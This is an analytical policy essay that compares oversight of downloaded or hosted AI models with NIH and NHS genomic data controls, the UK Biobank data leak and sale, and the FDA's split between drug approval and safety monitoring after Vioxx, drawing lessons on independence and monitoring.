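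These powers give a public body some of the access that a developer loses when others download its model. The AI Office could demand the training details of a modified model from a company that has never spoken to the original developer. However, it has to know that the company exists, and the powers apply to providers, while few fine-tuners qualify as providers. The AI Office also supervises mainly through discussion. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it planned to intensify its technical talks with companies after August 2026 and to use formal powers when those talks were not enough.

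Even a formal recall would be fully effective only for a hosted model. If the pharmacy chain had published its modified weights, it could take them off its website, but copies already downloaded would still work.

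## Genomic data: approval committees and later checks

Organisations that hold genetic and medical data have dealt with the problem of downloaded copies for much longer than AI developers. Since 2007, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run dbGaP, a central database through which approved researchers get people's genetic data. Once a university has a copy, NIH can't watch what happens to it, just as Meta couldn't watch people running LLaMA. But auditors and investigators have examined the arrangements for such data in the United States and Britain and published their findings.

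### What an NIH committee decides

Suppose a heart specialist at a university wants genetic records from a study of 8,000 volunteers. She and her university need an account in the system NIH uses for grant applications, and she must describe her project. A data access committee then decides whether she gets the records. Its members are NIH employees with expertise in fields such as science, ethics or research on human subjects.

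According to *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019), an audit by the US health department's (HHS) inspector general, a committee checks that each data request is complete and that the proposed use fits the volunteers' consent and any other limits on the data. NIH has turned down researchers whose stated project didn't match the data they asked for.

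The university must also sign, agreeing to a code of conduct and to NIH's security practices, which cover servers, copies and the destruction of data. It is then responsible for compliance. NIH told the auditors that applying its policies directly to individual investigators would be inefficient and hard to monitor. This arrangement resembles the institutional vouching that Feldman and colleagues propose for biological tools, and a university has the same weak incentive to scrutinize its own staff.

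NIH publishes the part of its approval record that lists each dataset's approved users, their institutions and their proposed research. Anyone can compare a suspicious paper with the approved purpose, but they can't check unpublished work this way.

### The 2019 audit

The audit covered only foreign lead researchers' access to genomic data, although its title refers to sensitive data in general. Between June 2017 and September 2018, the auditors read NIH's policies, interviewed staff and examined 20 requests from such researchers. NIH had approved all 20 in line with its policy, so in this small sample the committees were doing their assigned job.

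The auditors complained that the committees' job was too narrow. NIH had not considered national security when approving foreign recipients, including two Chinese companies that the FBI had linked to the Chinese government. None of the ten committee members whose qualifications the auditors reviewed had a professional background in national security. NIH also didn't verify that foreign researchers had completed security training or that their institutions had a security plan. As far as its officials knew, nobody had ever tested the user agreements in a foreign court.

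| Recommendation | NIH's response |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of foreign researchers' access | Rejected |
| Develop a security framework | Rejected, because NIH believed it had one |
| Add security controls for foreign researchers | Rejected |
| Keep the data-sharing policy current with security threats | Accepted |
| Require security training and plans before access | Accepted, though NIH promised only to study whether it could require training |
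| Verify that recipients meet those requirements | Rejected |

NIH reasonably objected that the auditors relied heavily on one FBI agent's testimony about a "theoretical risk", which they hadn't verified, and that training would do little to stop someone who meant harm. Its claim that the system had so far protected the data is less convincing, because NIH had no routine way of checking. The auditors couldn't say how many recipients had broken their agreements either, because they examined NIH's procedures but not what recipients did with the data.

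NIH later tightened its conditions. From January 2025, new and renewed agreements required recipients to attest that their computer systems met a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases. Both rules mainly strengthen approval. The ban goes further than the auditors recommended, and it excludes Chinese hospitals that are honest along with any that aren't. The attestation sets a clearer standard for storing data, but it's still a promise. Neither rule lets NIH see what an approved laboratory does with its copy of the data.

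### NHS audits and the missing sanction

England's health service audits organisations that receive its patient data. An organisation that wants data signs a framework contract and a separate agreement for the particular data, as NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* explains. Auditors later check its conduct against both. When NHS Digital, which then ran the scheme, audited the British Thoracic Society in May 2022, it held remote interviews over nine days about matters including the society's use of hospital records. NHS England now publishes the audit reports monthly and names the organisations. Its *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists the company Beamtree UK and an Oxford University department among those for July.

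The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reviewed seven years of these audits and reported in 2022 that hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements. According to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022), the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches, meaning they were handling data outside the contract and might be failing to protect confidentiality. In another case, local health commissioners let the company Virgin Care receive identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission.

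"Hundreds" is a count, so estimating how common breaches are also requires knowing how many organisations the auditors checked and how they chose them. Auditors who visit the recipients they worry about will find more breaches than auditors who pick at random. Even so, the count shows that established institutions cannot be trusted to follow an agreement just because they signed it.

None of the organisations in breach lost access to patient data, according to IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ*. This matters because an audit deters carelessness mainly through what follows it:

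expected loss from a breach = P(audit) × P(auditors find it) × P(withdrawal, once found) × value of access

As an invented example, suppose access is worth £1 million a year to a company. If there is a 10% chance of an audit, an 80% chance that the auditors find a breach and a 25% chance that the NHS then withdraws access, the company's expected loss is £20,000. If the NHS never withdraws access, this loss is zero however many auditors it hires. A hospital or university may be confident that the NHS needs its work too much to cut it off. Recipients do have other reasons to comply, including the embarrassment of a published report and the possibility of a follow-up review.

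The NHS body that shares the data also runs the audits of recipients, whom it calls "customers", and it describes these audits as independent. The auditors had the contracts and could question the people who signed them. At least up to 2022, the body had not withdrawn access to the data even after the worst findings.

### How UK Biobank's data got out

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. It opened the data to researchers in 2012, and for years it sent approved researchers copies to analyse on their own computers. Institutions signed a contract, usually for three years, that required them to keep the data secure and delete it at the end.

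Some copies ended up on public websites by accident. Journals commonly expect researchers to publish their code, and some researchers posted it on GitHub with the volunteers' data attached. UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The files carried no names, but that offered limited protection. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a *Guardian* reporter, in an investigation published in March 2026, used a consenting volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses. One exposed file covered more than 400,000 people. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that there was no evidence of any participant being unwillingly identified. The reporter's test doesn't contradict this,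 because the volunteer had agreed to it, but a relative or employer might know the same facts and use them to find someone's records without permission.

A month later somebody offered the data for sale. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff checked more than 160 listings that mentioned the organisation and found three that appeared to offer volunteers' records. Alibaba removed those three, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

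In its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) explains how its analysts traced the listings. They could match coded participant numbers, even in a seller's screenshot, to the project that had received them. One set led to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a postgraduate had borrowed a colleague's login. Another led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account. The approver had vetted neither of them. (The minister who told Parliament about the sale called it a "legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization", according to TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China*. The committee's later account is the better guide, although it too depends heavily on what the hospitals said.)

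| Exposure | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Files on GitHub | UK Biobank pursued such files, and the *Guardian* reported on their extent | At least 80 takedown notices |
| First Xianyu listing | Anonymous email | Ban on the Second Xiangya Hospital |
| Second Xianyu listing | UK Biobank's search after the email | Ban on two hospitals, which UK Biobank may reconsider |
| Third Xianyu listing | The same search | Ban on Tongji Hospital |
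| Training material from MUMDATA, a Chinese data-analysis company | Second anonymous email | Demand that Soochow University have the data removed and explain its role |

The second listing was the least clear. A screenshot contained codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner while it was still investigating, so any honest researchers there also lost access.

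UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but the company missed the listings. The independent risk expert whom the committee consulted thought that UK Biobank might never have known of the sale without a stranger's tip-off.

The committee was only partly separate from the people it investigated. Its five members included the chair of the committee that oversees access, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. They knew the system well, and their report is frank about how slow UK Biobank was to police researchers. But someone with no past approvals to defend might have questioned more closely whether particular institutions should have had access.

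### Bringing researchers to the data

The people behind the listings seem to have taken the records from a system designed to keep them in. Since 2021, UK Biobank has let researchers study the data on servers in Britain through its secure Research Analysis Platform. In 2024 it made the platform the default and marked its data files as non-downloadable. Researchers still had to export their results, such as averages and graphs, and there was no check on whether a file labelled as results contained people's records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data and exported it that way.

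The data holder may not be the one monitoring a secure environment. The American company that runs UK Biobank's platform watched for unusual downloads and alerted UK Biobank after the event. UK Biobank held the applications and had the power to ban, but it did not hold the records of use. To investigate the sale, it had to get archived logs from the company, which went back only to mid-2024 and might be incomplete. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that audit logs need to be tied to institutional accountability for what happens after access. Here that would mean deciding in advance who reads an alert about a download and how soon they must call the hospital.

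NIH has a similar arrangement for All of Us, which holds health information from more than a million volunteers. NIH funds an outside organisation to run the data centre. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit published in September 2025, examined whether NIH had made sure that this organisation limited access adequately and put the required security controls in place. It concluded that NIH needed to improve cybersecurity. Centralising data reduces the number of copies to protect, but the data holder then has to supervise whoever runs the centre.

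After the sale, the UK government promised guidance on controlling research data in its *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026). The guidance focuses on an existing framework, the "Five Safes": safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Approval involves judging projects and people, while monitoring can cover settings and outputs. The framework's value depends on how each of the five is tested. UK Biobank had used it for years, but had originally treated a signed contract as the safe setting and a review of publications as the check on outputs.

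UK Biobank's own changes do more for monitoring. It suspended the platform on 23 April and decided not to reopen it until every outgoing file could be checked. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out a phased return in which researchers would at first take out no results, then have a few checked by hand, and from early 2027 use an automated system. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* also reports mandatory two-factor sign-in, a 15-minute timeout and limits on data transfers. Two-factor sign-in should stop a thief with a stolen password, but it won't stop a researcher from sharing access by reading the code out to a colleague.

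Approval is stricter as well. UK Biobank will readmit only researchers and institutions that have completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects. The deletion requirement is overdue: of the roughly 1,500 institutions allowed to download data before the 2024 change, about 700 had failed to confirm by June 2026 that they had deleted it. The oversight committee wants audits of deletion, which UK Biobank's contract already allows. Losing access to the platform gives institutions a strong reason to cooperate only if they still want to use the data. Audits could also miss a copy on someone's laptop, even if they confirm that the institution's server is empty.

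### What the controls cost researchers

Closing the platform stopped analyses halfway through. UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers, and some wrote back about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded projects at risk. UK Biobank offered six-month extensions and paid for data storage during the closure, but this may not have helped students much if their funding ran out in the summer.

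Researchers were first told to expect a return in early May. In November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that an independent security company had passed the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data authorities. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announced a session for 16 December on the "staged reopening". In the meantime, UK Biobank closed applications for new projects, which it hoped to reopen in late 2026. Its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) put the next release in the first half of 2027.

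Checking files takes a lot of staff time even when everything works. UK Biobank estimated that a full manual system would need more than 80 full-time staff. At 1,600 hours each per year, 80 staff would provide 128,000 hours, or about six for each of some 20,000 researchers. Anyone who refines an analysis every week would use that up quickly. Automation would reduce the work, but it would block some safe files and release some unsafe ones, and somebody would still have to review the files it can't classify.

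Researchers also lose some freedom in how they work. Scientists who analyse medical images objected to the 2024 move because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created exemptions that let about 200 institutions keep downloads. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the committee had struck the right balance, and warned that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle the science. Without better tools, stricter rules will lead to more exemptions, and so to more downloaded copies that nobody can monitor.

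### How far the comparison goes

Checking a file at UK Biobank is easier than monitoring the use of an AI model. The checker has to determine whether a table contains individual people's records, and software can help, while an AI host often has to judge the customer's intent. The data holder can also withhold the dangerous part, since most researchers need to take away only averages and graphs, but a hosted model's answer may itself be dangerous.

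Genomic data checks overlap with AI oversight when researchers train an AI model on volunteers' records inside the platform and then ask to export it as a research result. The oversight committee warned that such a model might reproduce the records when prompted. A checker could clear a table of averages in minutes but would find model weights much harder to check.

The harms also differ. Exposing genomic data harms the volunteers even if no one uses it, so a data holder can treat any leaked file as a breach. Someone may use a leaked copy of a language model only to write homework, or to help commit a serious crime, and the developer can't determine which just by finding the copy.

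Most recipients of genomic data are hospitals, universities and companies that can be contacted and have reputations to protect. UK Biobank could write to a named lead researcher within days and threaten to withdraw the whole institution's access. By contrast, many people who download an open AI model have no contract, no sponsor and no need for further access.

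## Drug approval and safety monitoring at the US Food and Drug Administration

NHS Digital and UK Biobank checked on recipients they had approved themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead had one office decide whether a company could sell a medicine and another study the harm it caused once patients were taking it. Congress, its auditors and a committee of scientists examined this arrangement after September 2004, when the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. They found that the monitoring office had its own staff but depended on the approving office for almost everything else.

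### Two offices and one decision

In FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do if one later proved harmful. The Office of Drug Safety, in the same center, analysed reports of side effects and gave advice. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the safety office as a consultant with no independent power to decide.

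The approving office was also much larger. In fiscal year 2005 it had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office's main surveillance division completed about 600 safety reviews in 2004. The approving office requested 71% of them, so it chose most of the questions the division studied. The division started only 7% on its own initiative.

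FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, but it had no explicit power to order a new warning. A safety officer who wanted one had to persuade the office that approved the drug, which then had to get the manufacturer to agree to the wording. Ten drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006, and their manufacturers withdrew all of them voluntarily.

The internal step could take months, as it did with the painkiller Bextra. In March 2004, safety staff recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind, because severe skin reactions were reported among users at 20 times the rate in the general population. The approving division disagreed at first and asked for another analysis. It accepted the warning about five months later, and in April 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, to take Bextra off the market.

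### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the office that approved the drug, told a Senate hearing that the trials had shown no increased risk of heart attack or stroke (Kweder 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). At the same hearing, David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, cited a Merck study from before the approval in which low-dose Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack nearly sevenfold (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Kweder was describing all the trials and Graham only one, which may partly explain why their accounts differ.

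In November 2000, a Merck trial of 8,000 patients called VIGOR found that high-dose Vioxx carried five times the heart attack risk of naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group to test this claim, because untreated patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered and dropped out. FDA and Merck added the results to the label in April 2002, 17 months later, along with advice against long-term use of the high dose. According to Graham, doctors kept prescribing the high dose just as often.

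More power would not have helped the safety office much in 2001. Its staff reviewed the side-effect reports that year and concluded that they did not establish that Vioxx caused heart problems. The difficulty is that

number of reports = number of users × yearly risk × share of cases that doctors report.

Suppose a million older people take a painkiller, and 1% of them would have a heart attack in a year anyway. If the drug raises the risk by half, there are 15,000 heart attacks. If doctors report 1% of them, FDA receives 150 reports. But a harmless drug would also produce 150 reports, from 10,000 heart attacks, if doctors reported 1.5%. FDA did not know the share that doctors reported, so it couldn't tell the two apart. A twentyfold rise in a rare skin disease, as with Bextra, is much harder to explain away. (The figures for the painkiller are invented.)

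To get better data, Graham spent nearly three years on a study of patient records with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group. The study covered 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, a similar drug, high-dose Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7 times, and low-dose Vioxx increased it 1.5 times.

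In August 2004 Graham prepared to present these results at a conference and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change that conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting. The head of the approving office suggested in an email that he revise it because FDA was not planning such a warning. Kweder replied that colleagues had raised scientific questions, including whether the data supported a complete ban on the high dose, and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. The accounts conflict on whether Graham was pressured, but in both, staff of the office that had approved Vioxx commented on a safety finding before its release, and Graham then revised his conclusions.

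Graham also met resistance in his own office. He said that at a meeting on 22 September, a senior safety manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx. One of its long trials, in people at risk of colon polyps, had found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo after 18 months of use. Kweder credited FDA for insisting that Merck monitor heart risks in its trials. The toll remained uncertain even after the withdrawal. Graham applied the risks from two Merck trials to American users and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. A report on his own study gave a figure of nearly 28,000.

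### What the auditors and the scientists found

In its March 2006 review, GAO found that FDA had no set criteria for when to add a warning or withdraw a drug, so decisions rested on the judgment of whoever was reviewing the data. Safety staff said they had sent reports to the approving office and heard nothing back. Their managers kept no record of what became of the advice, and the safety office couldn't give GAO a list of the actions it had recommended in 2004. The office and its predecessors had also had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary.

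The approving office could also decide whether safety staff presented their findings to outside experts. In March 2003 an advisory committee met to discuss Arava, an arthritis drug that safety staff wanted withdrawn because of liver failure. The approving division presented its own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs. A year later, FDA kept a safety officer from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The heads of the drug centre and the approving office later told GAO that this had been a mistake.

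The safety staff may have been wrong about Arava. A panel of senior FDA staff reviewed 16 cases of liver failure and judged that the drug had probably caused only 2. The director of the safety office also disagreed with his staff's recommendation, and the advisory committee voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. But the committee would have had better grounds for its vote if it had heard the opposing analysis.

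GAO chose Arava and three other drugs because each had a serious safety problem, and it warned that the cases might not be typical. FDA objected that the two offices were equal partners and cooperated in the vast majority of cases. Even if that is true, a monitor's independence matters most in the few cases where the offices disagree.

The Institute of Medicine, a body of scientists that advises the government, published its own review in September 2006. *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of that review, traced part of the conflict to training. Most reviewers in the approving office were doctors used to randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and they often regarded evidence from patient records as "soft". Safety staff relied on such records because few trials are large or long enough to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear.

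Drug company fees added to the imbalance. Companies had paid them since 1992 to speed up FDA's reviews, and the fees came with deadlines. FDA had to report to Congress on how fast it reviewed applications but had no similar targets for safety monitoring. Until 2002 it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. After that it could spend only about 5% of them this way, and for at most three years after a drug's approval. The committee had stronger evidence that staff put work with deadlines first than it had for critics' view that the fees had made the companies into FDA's clients.

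FDA also lacked the means to get better data. It could rarely require a company to study a drug already on sale, and by one estimate, companies completed 24% of promised studies between 1991 and 2003. FDA couldn't easily do the research itself either. A long safety trial cost $3 million to $7 million, while FDA's new contracts for outside research on patient records averaged about $1.1 million a year.

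Graham had a further complaint, that FDA treated a drug as safe until someone proved with 95% certainty that it was not. He overstated this, because passing a 95% statistical test doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the drug is harmful. His underlying point is sound, though. Let p be the probability that a drug causes the suspected harm, H the harm a warning would prevent if it does, and C the cost of an unnecessary warning. A warning is worthwhile when

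p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H).

If missing a real risk does four times as much harm as issuing a false warning, the FDA should warn whenever the probability that the risk is real exceeds 20%. There is no reason to use the same threshold for approving a drug, because the consequences of a mistake are different.

### A separate centre or joint authority

In April 2005, Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed taking the safety office out of the drug centre. The U.S. Senate's *Food and Drug Administration Safety Act of 2005* (2005) would have created a new centre whose director reported to the head of FDA. The director could order studies, new warnings and limits on distribution, and could withdraw a drug after consulting the centre that had approved it. FDA would have had to publish the position of each person consulted, which would have made it harder to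 hide a disagreement like the one over Vioxx. FDAnews' *Senate Bill Would Create Independent FDA Drug Safety Center* (2005) reported funding of $500 million over five years. The money would have come from taxes rather than company fees, according to Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety Bill Authorizes Fines On Industry* (2005).

The bill also set fines for companies that ignored an order, starting at $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubling to a maximum of $2 million per 30-day period. The power to withdraw approval would have been a more serious threat, because these fines were small compared with the sales of a successful drug. Graham understood that Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, had brought its manufacturer about $2 million a day.

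Graham made the best case for separation, arguing that reviewers who have declared a drug safe and effective will resist evidence that they were wrong, and that the law should not make them judges of that evidence. The economists' theory of separate regulators supports his conclusion, although it deals with bribery rather than reviewers' pride. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004) reports that even Kweder called an independent safety office an idea worth looking at carefully. According to the Senate Finance Committee (2007), a Dr Nissen at first had concerns about a separate centre but came to support it after talking to more FDA staff.

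The best case against a separate safety centre came from the drug centre's acting director, Galson (2005), in *Statement of Steven Galson, M.D., M.P.H*. He pointed out that a drug on sale for one disease is often in trials for another, so the approving office receives new trial data while the safety office receives reports from patients. A sound decision needs both. He also said about half the work of reviewing a new drug already concerned safety. A centre responsible only for harm might also be too quick to withdraw a drug, because the public would blame it for deaths from side effects but not for deaths among patients who lost their treatment.

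The Institute of Medicine's committee proposed a compromise. It recommended putting a member of the safety office on every review team and giving both offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval, according to the National Academies, the institute's parent body. Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says* reports that the committee thought a separate centre might become necessary if such reforms fell short.

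Joint authority can mean two very different things. Suppose each office independently recognises 70% of dangerous drugs and wrongly condemns 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous drugs caught | Safe drugs wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 70% | 10% |
| Both must agree to act | 49% | 1% |
| Either may act alone | 91% | 19% |

If both offices must agree before acting, the approving office keeps its veto and the system catches fewer dangerous drugs than one office would alone. If either office can act alone, the monitoring office has real power, but more patients lose useful medicines. The difference between the two rules would be smaller in practice than in these invented figures, because the offices read much of the same evidence and would often make the same mistakes. A reform that gives two bodies joint authority still has to specify what happens when they disagree.

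### The 2007 Act and its results

Grassley and Dodd reintroduced their proposal for a separate centre in January 2007. Congress did not create the centre, but that September it passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. FDA said the act gave it new safety powers and more money for drug safety, from both taxes and company fees.

The Act let FDA require a company to study a drug already on sale when new evidence of a serious risk emerged. It also let FDA order label changes on a timetable. Once FDA notifies a company that a label needs a new warning, the company has 30 days to propose the wording or object. Talks may last another 30 days, or longer if FDA extends them. FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. These steps take up to 90 days without an extension, whereas the Vioxx label took 17 months. But the 90 days start only when FDA decides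 that the label should change, and Bextra's five-month delay came before that, while the two offices were still arguing.

The Act also required FDA to look for harm instead of waiting for reports of it, through an active surveillance system with access to data on 100 million people by July 2012. In the system FDA built, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run FDA's queries on them and send back the results. FDA can therefore learn how many people took a drug as well as how many fell ill, which it could not do from the side-effect reports on Vioxx. Anthropic's plan for customers' logs also leaves the records with their owners.

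These changes gave FDA more power over drug companies, but did less to give the safety office power over the approving office. The safety office, which FDA had renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology in 2006, stayed in the drug centre. FDA later said a lack of funding had delayed its efforts to give the office more responsibility for decisions. According to Pink Sheet, GAO rejected this explanation and said FDA needed a deadline.

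FDA's follow-up also remained weak. In 2006, GAO had recommended that FDA systematically track safety recommendations and their outcomes. A GAO audit released in January 2016 found that FDA's data on safety issues and post-approval studies were still incomplete and out of date. By then, FDA had the power to require these studies, but without reliable records its managers could not easily tell which companies were late.

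The poor records also make it hard to tell whether FDA now acts sooner. The best measure would be the time from a safety officer's first recommendation to a warning. Withdrawals are too rare to be a good substitute. The Institute of Medicine's chapter cites withdrawal rates of 1.56% for 1993–1996 and 5.34% for 1997–2000, but there were only 15 withdrawals between 1985 and 2000, so a few more or fewer would change the trend.

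Congress has renewed the fees that companies pay three times since 2007 without creating a separate safety centre. The current fee programme expires in September 2027, so Congress will soon have another chance to consider one.

### Four kinds of independence

In 2005 Galson called the two offices independent because they were in different parts of the drug centre. Graham thought the safety office had no independence that mattered. Both had a point, because a monitor can be independent in its staff, budget, reporting line and power to act, and the safety office was independent in only some of these ways.

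| | Safety office in 2005 | Centre proposed in 2005 | Joint authority, as proposed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Own staff | Own staff, transferred from the safety office | Own staff, with one on each review team |
| Budget | A small share of the drug centre's | Separate, from taxes | Within the drug centre |
| Reports to | Head of the drug centre, through another office | Head of FDA | Head of the drug centre |
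| Power to act | Advice only | Could order studies, warnings and withdrawals | Shared with the approving office |

The FDA's separate monitoring staff knew how to find harm in patient records and had not approved the drug themselves. Without them, Graham's study would probably not have been done. But they could study only what they could pay for. A separate budget would have protected their work from the deadlines that came with company fees.

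Who a safety monitor reports to matters most when the monitor finds something unwelcome. In 2005, FDA created a board to oversee safety issues and settle disputes between the offices. Members who had worked on a drug could not vote on it, but the board only advised the head of the drug centre, who was responsible for both approval and safety. A separate procedure for individual staff had the same weakness, because the centre's head helped decide which disputes to hear and then ruled on them. By February 2006, nobody had used either the board or the procedure to resolve a dispute.

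The power to act is the hardest of the four to replace. With it, the safety staff could have put a boxed warning on Bextra in March 2004. This power is also the most dangerous to give to a monitor that may be wrong, as the safety staff may have been about Arava. A less drastic option is to let a monitor act alone temporarily, for example by issuing a 60-day warning that lapses unless a more senior official confirms it.

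The same questions apply to the US Commerce Department, whose licensing and enforcement branches share a reporting line, and to AI companies. Anthropic's threat investigators can ban accounts, so they have the power FDA's safety staff lacked. But they depend on the company for their budget and report to its executives.

### Judging a product and judging a person

The FDA approves a drug for a population, weighing the benefits to all likely patients against the harm to a few. An AI company that vets a security firm is judging that one firm, including whether it is honest. If the AI company later becomes suspicious, it can suspend the firm's account without affecting other customers, whereas withdrawing Vioxx also took the drug away from patients it was helping. C in the formula for warnings is therefore much smaller for a single AI account, and the AI company can act on weaker evidence than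 the FDA needed.

An AI host that keeps logs also sees use directly. FDA's staff usually learned that a patient had taken a drug only after something went wrong and a doctor reported it. A host can count every request, including the harmless ones, and doesn't have to guess how many users it has. However, it usually can't see the result. A doctor knows that the patient had a heart attack, but a host that logs a request for attack code may never learn whether anyone used the code.

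FDA could spend three years on a study of Vioxx because a drug's side effects don't change while they are being studied. A malicious recipient of AI access, however, can learn what triggers an alert and rewrite the next request to avoid it. If AI monitoring took three years to produce findings, they would describe models and attack methods that were already out of date.

The FDA case most closely resembles a company's decision whether to release an AI model to everyone. The staff who approve a release judge a product for a whole population, and may later defend that judgment as FDA's reviewers defended Vioxx. An employee who has approved access for one security firm among thousands has much less reason to defend the decision.
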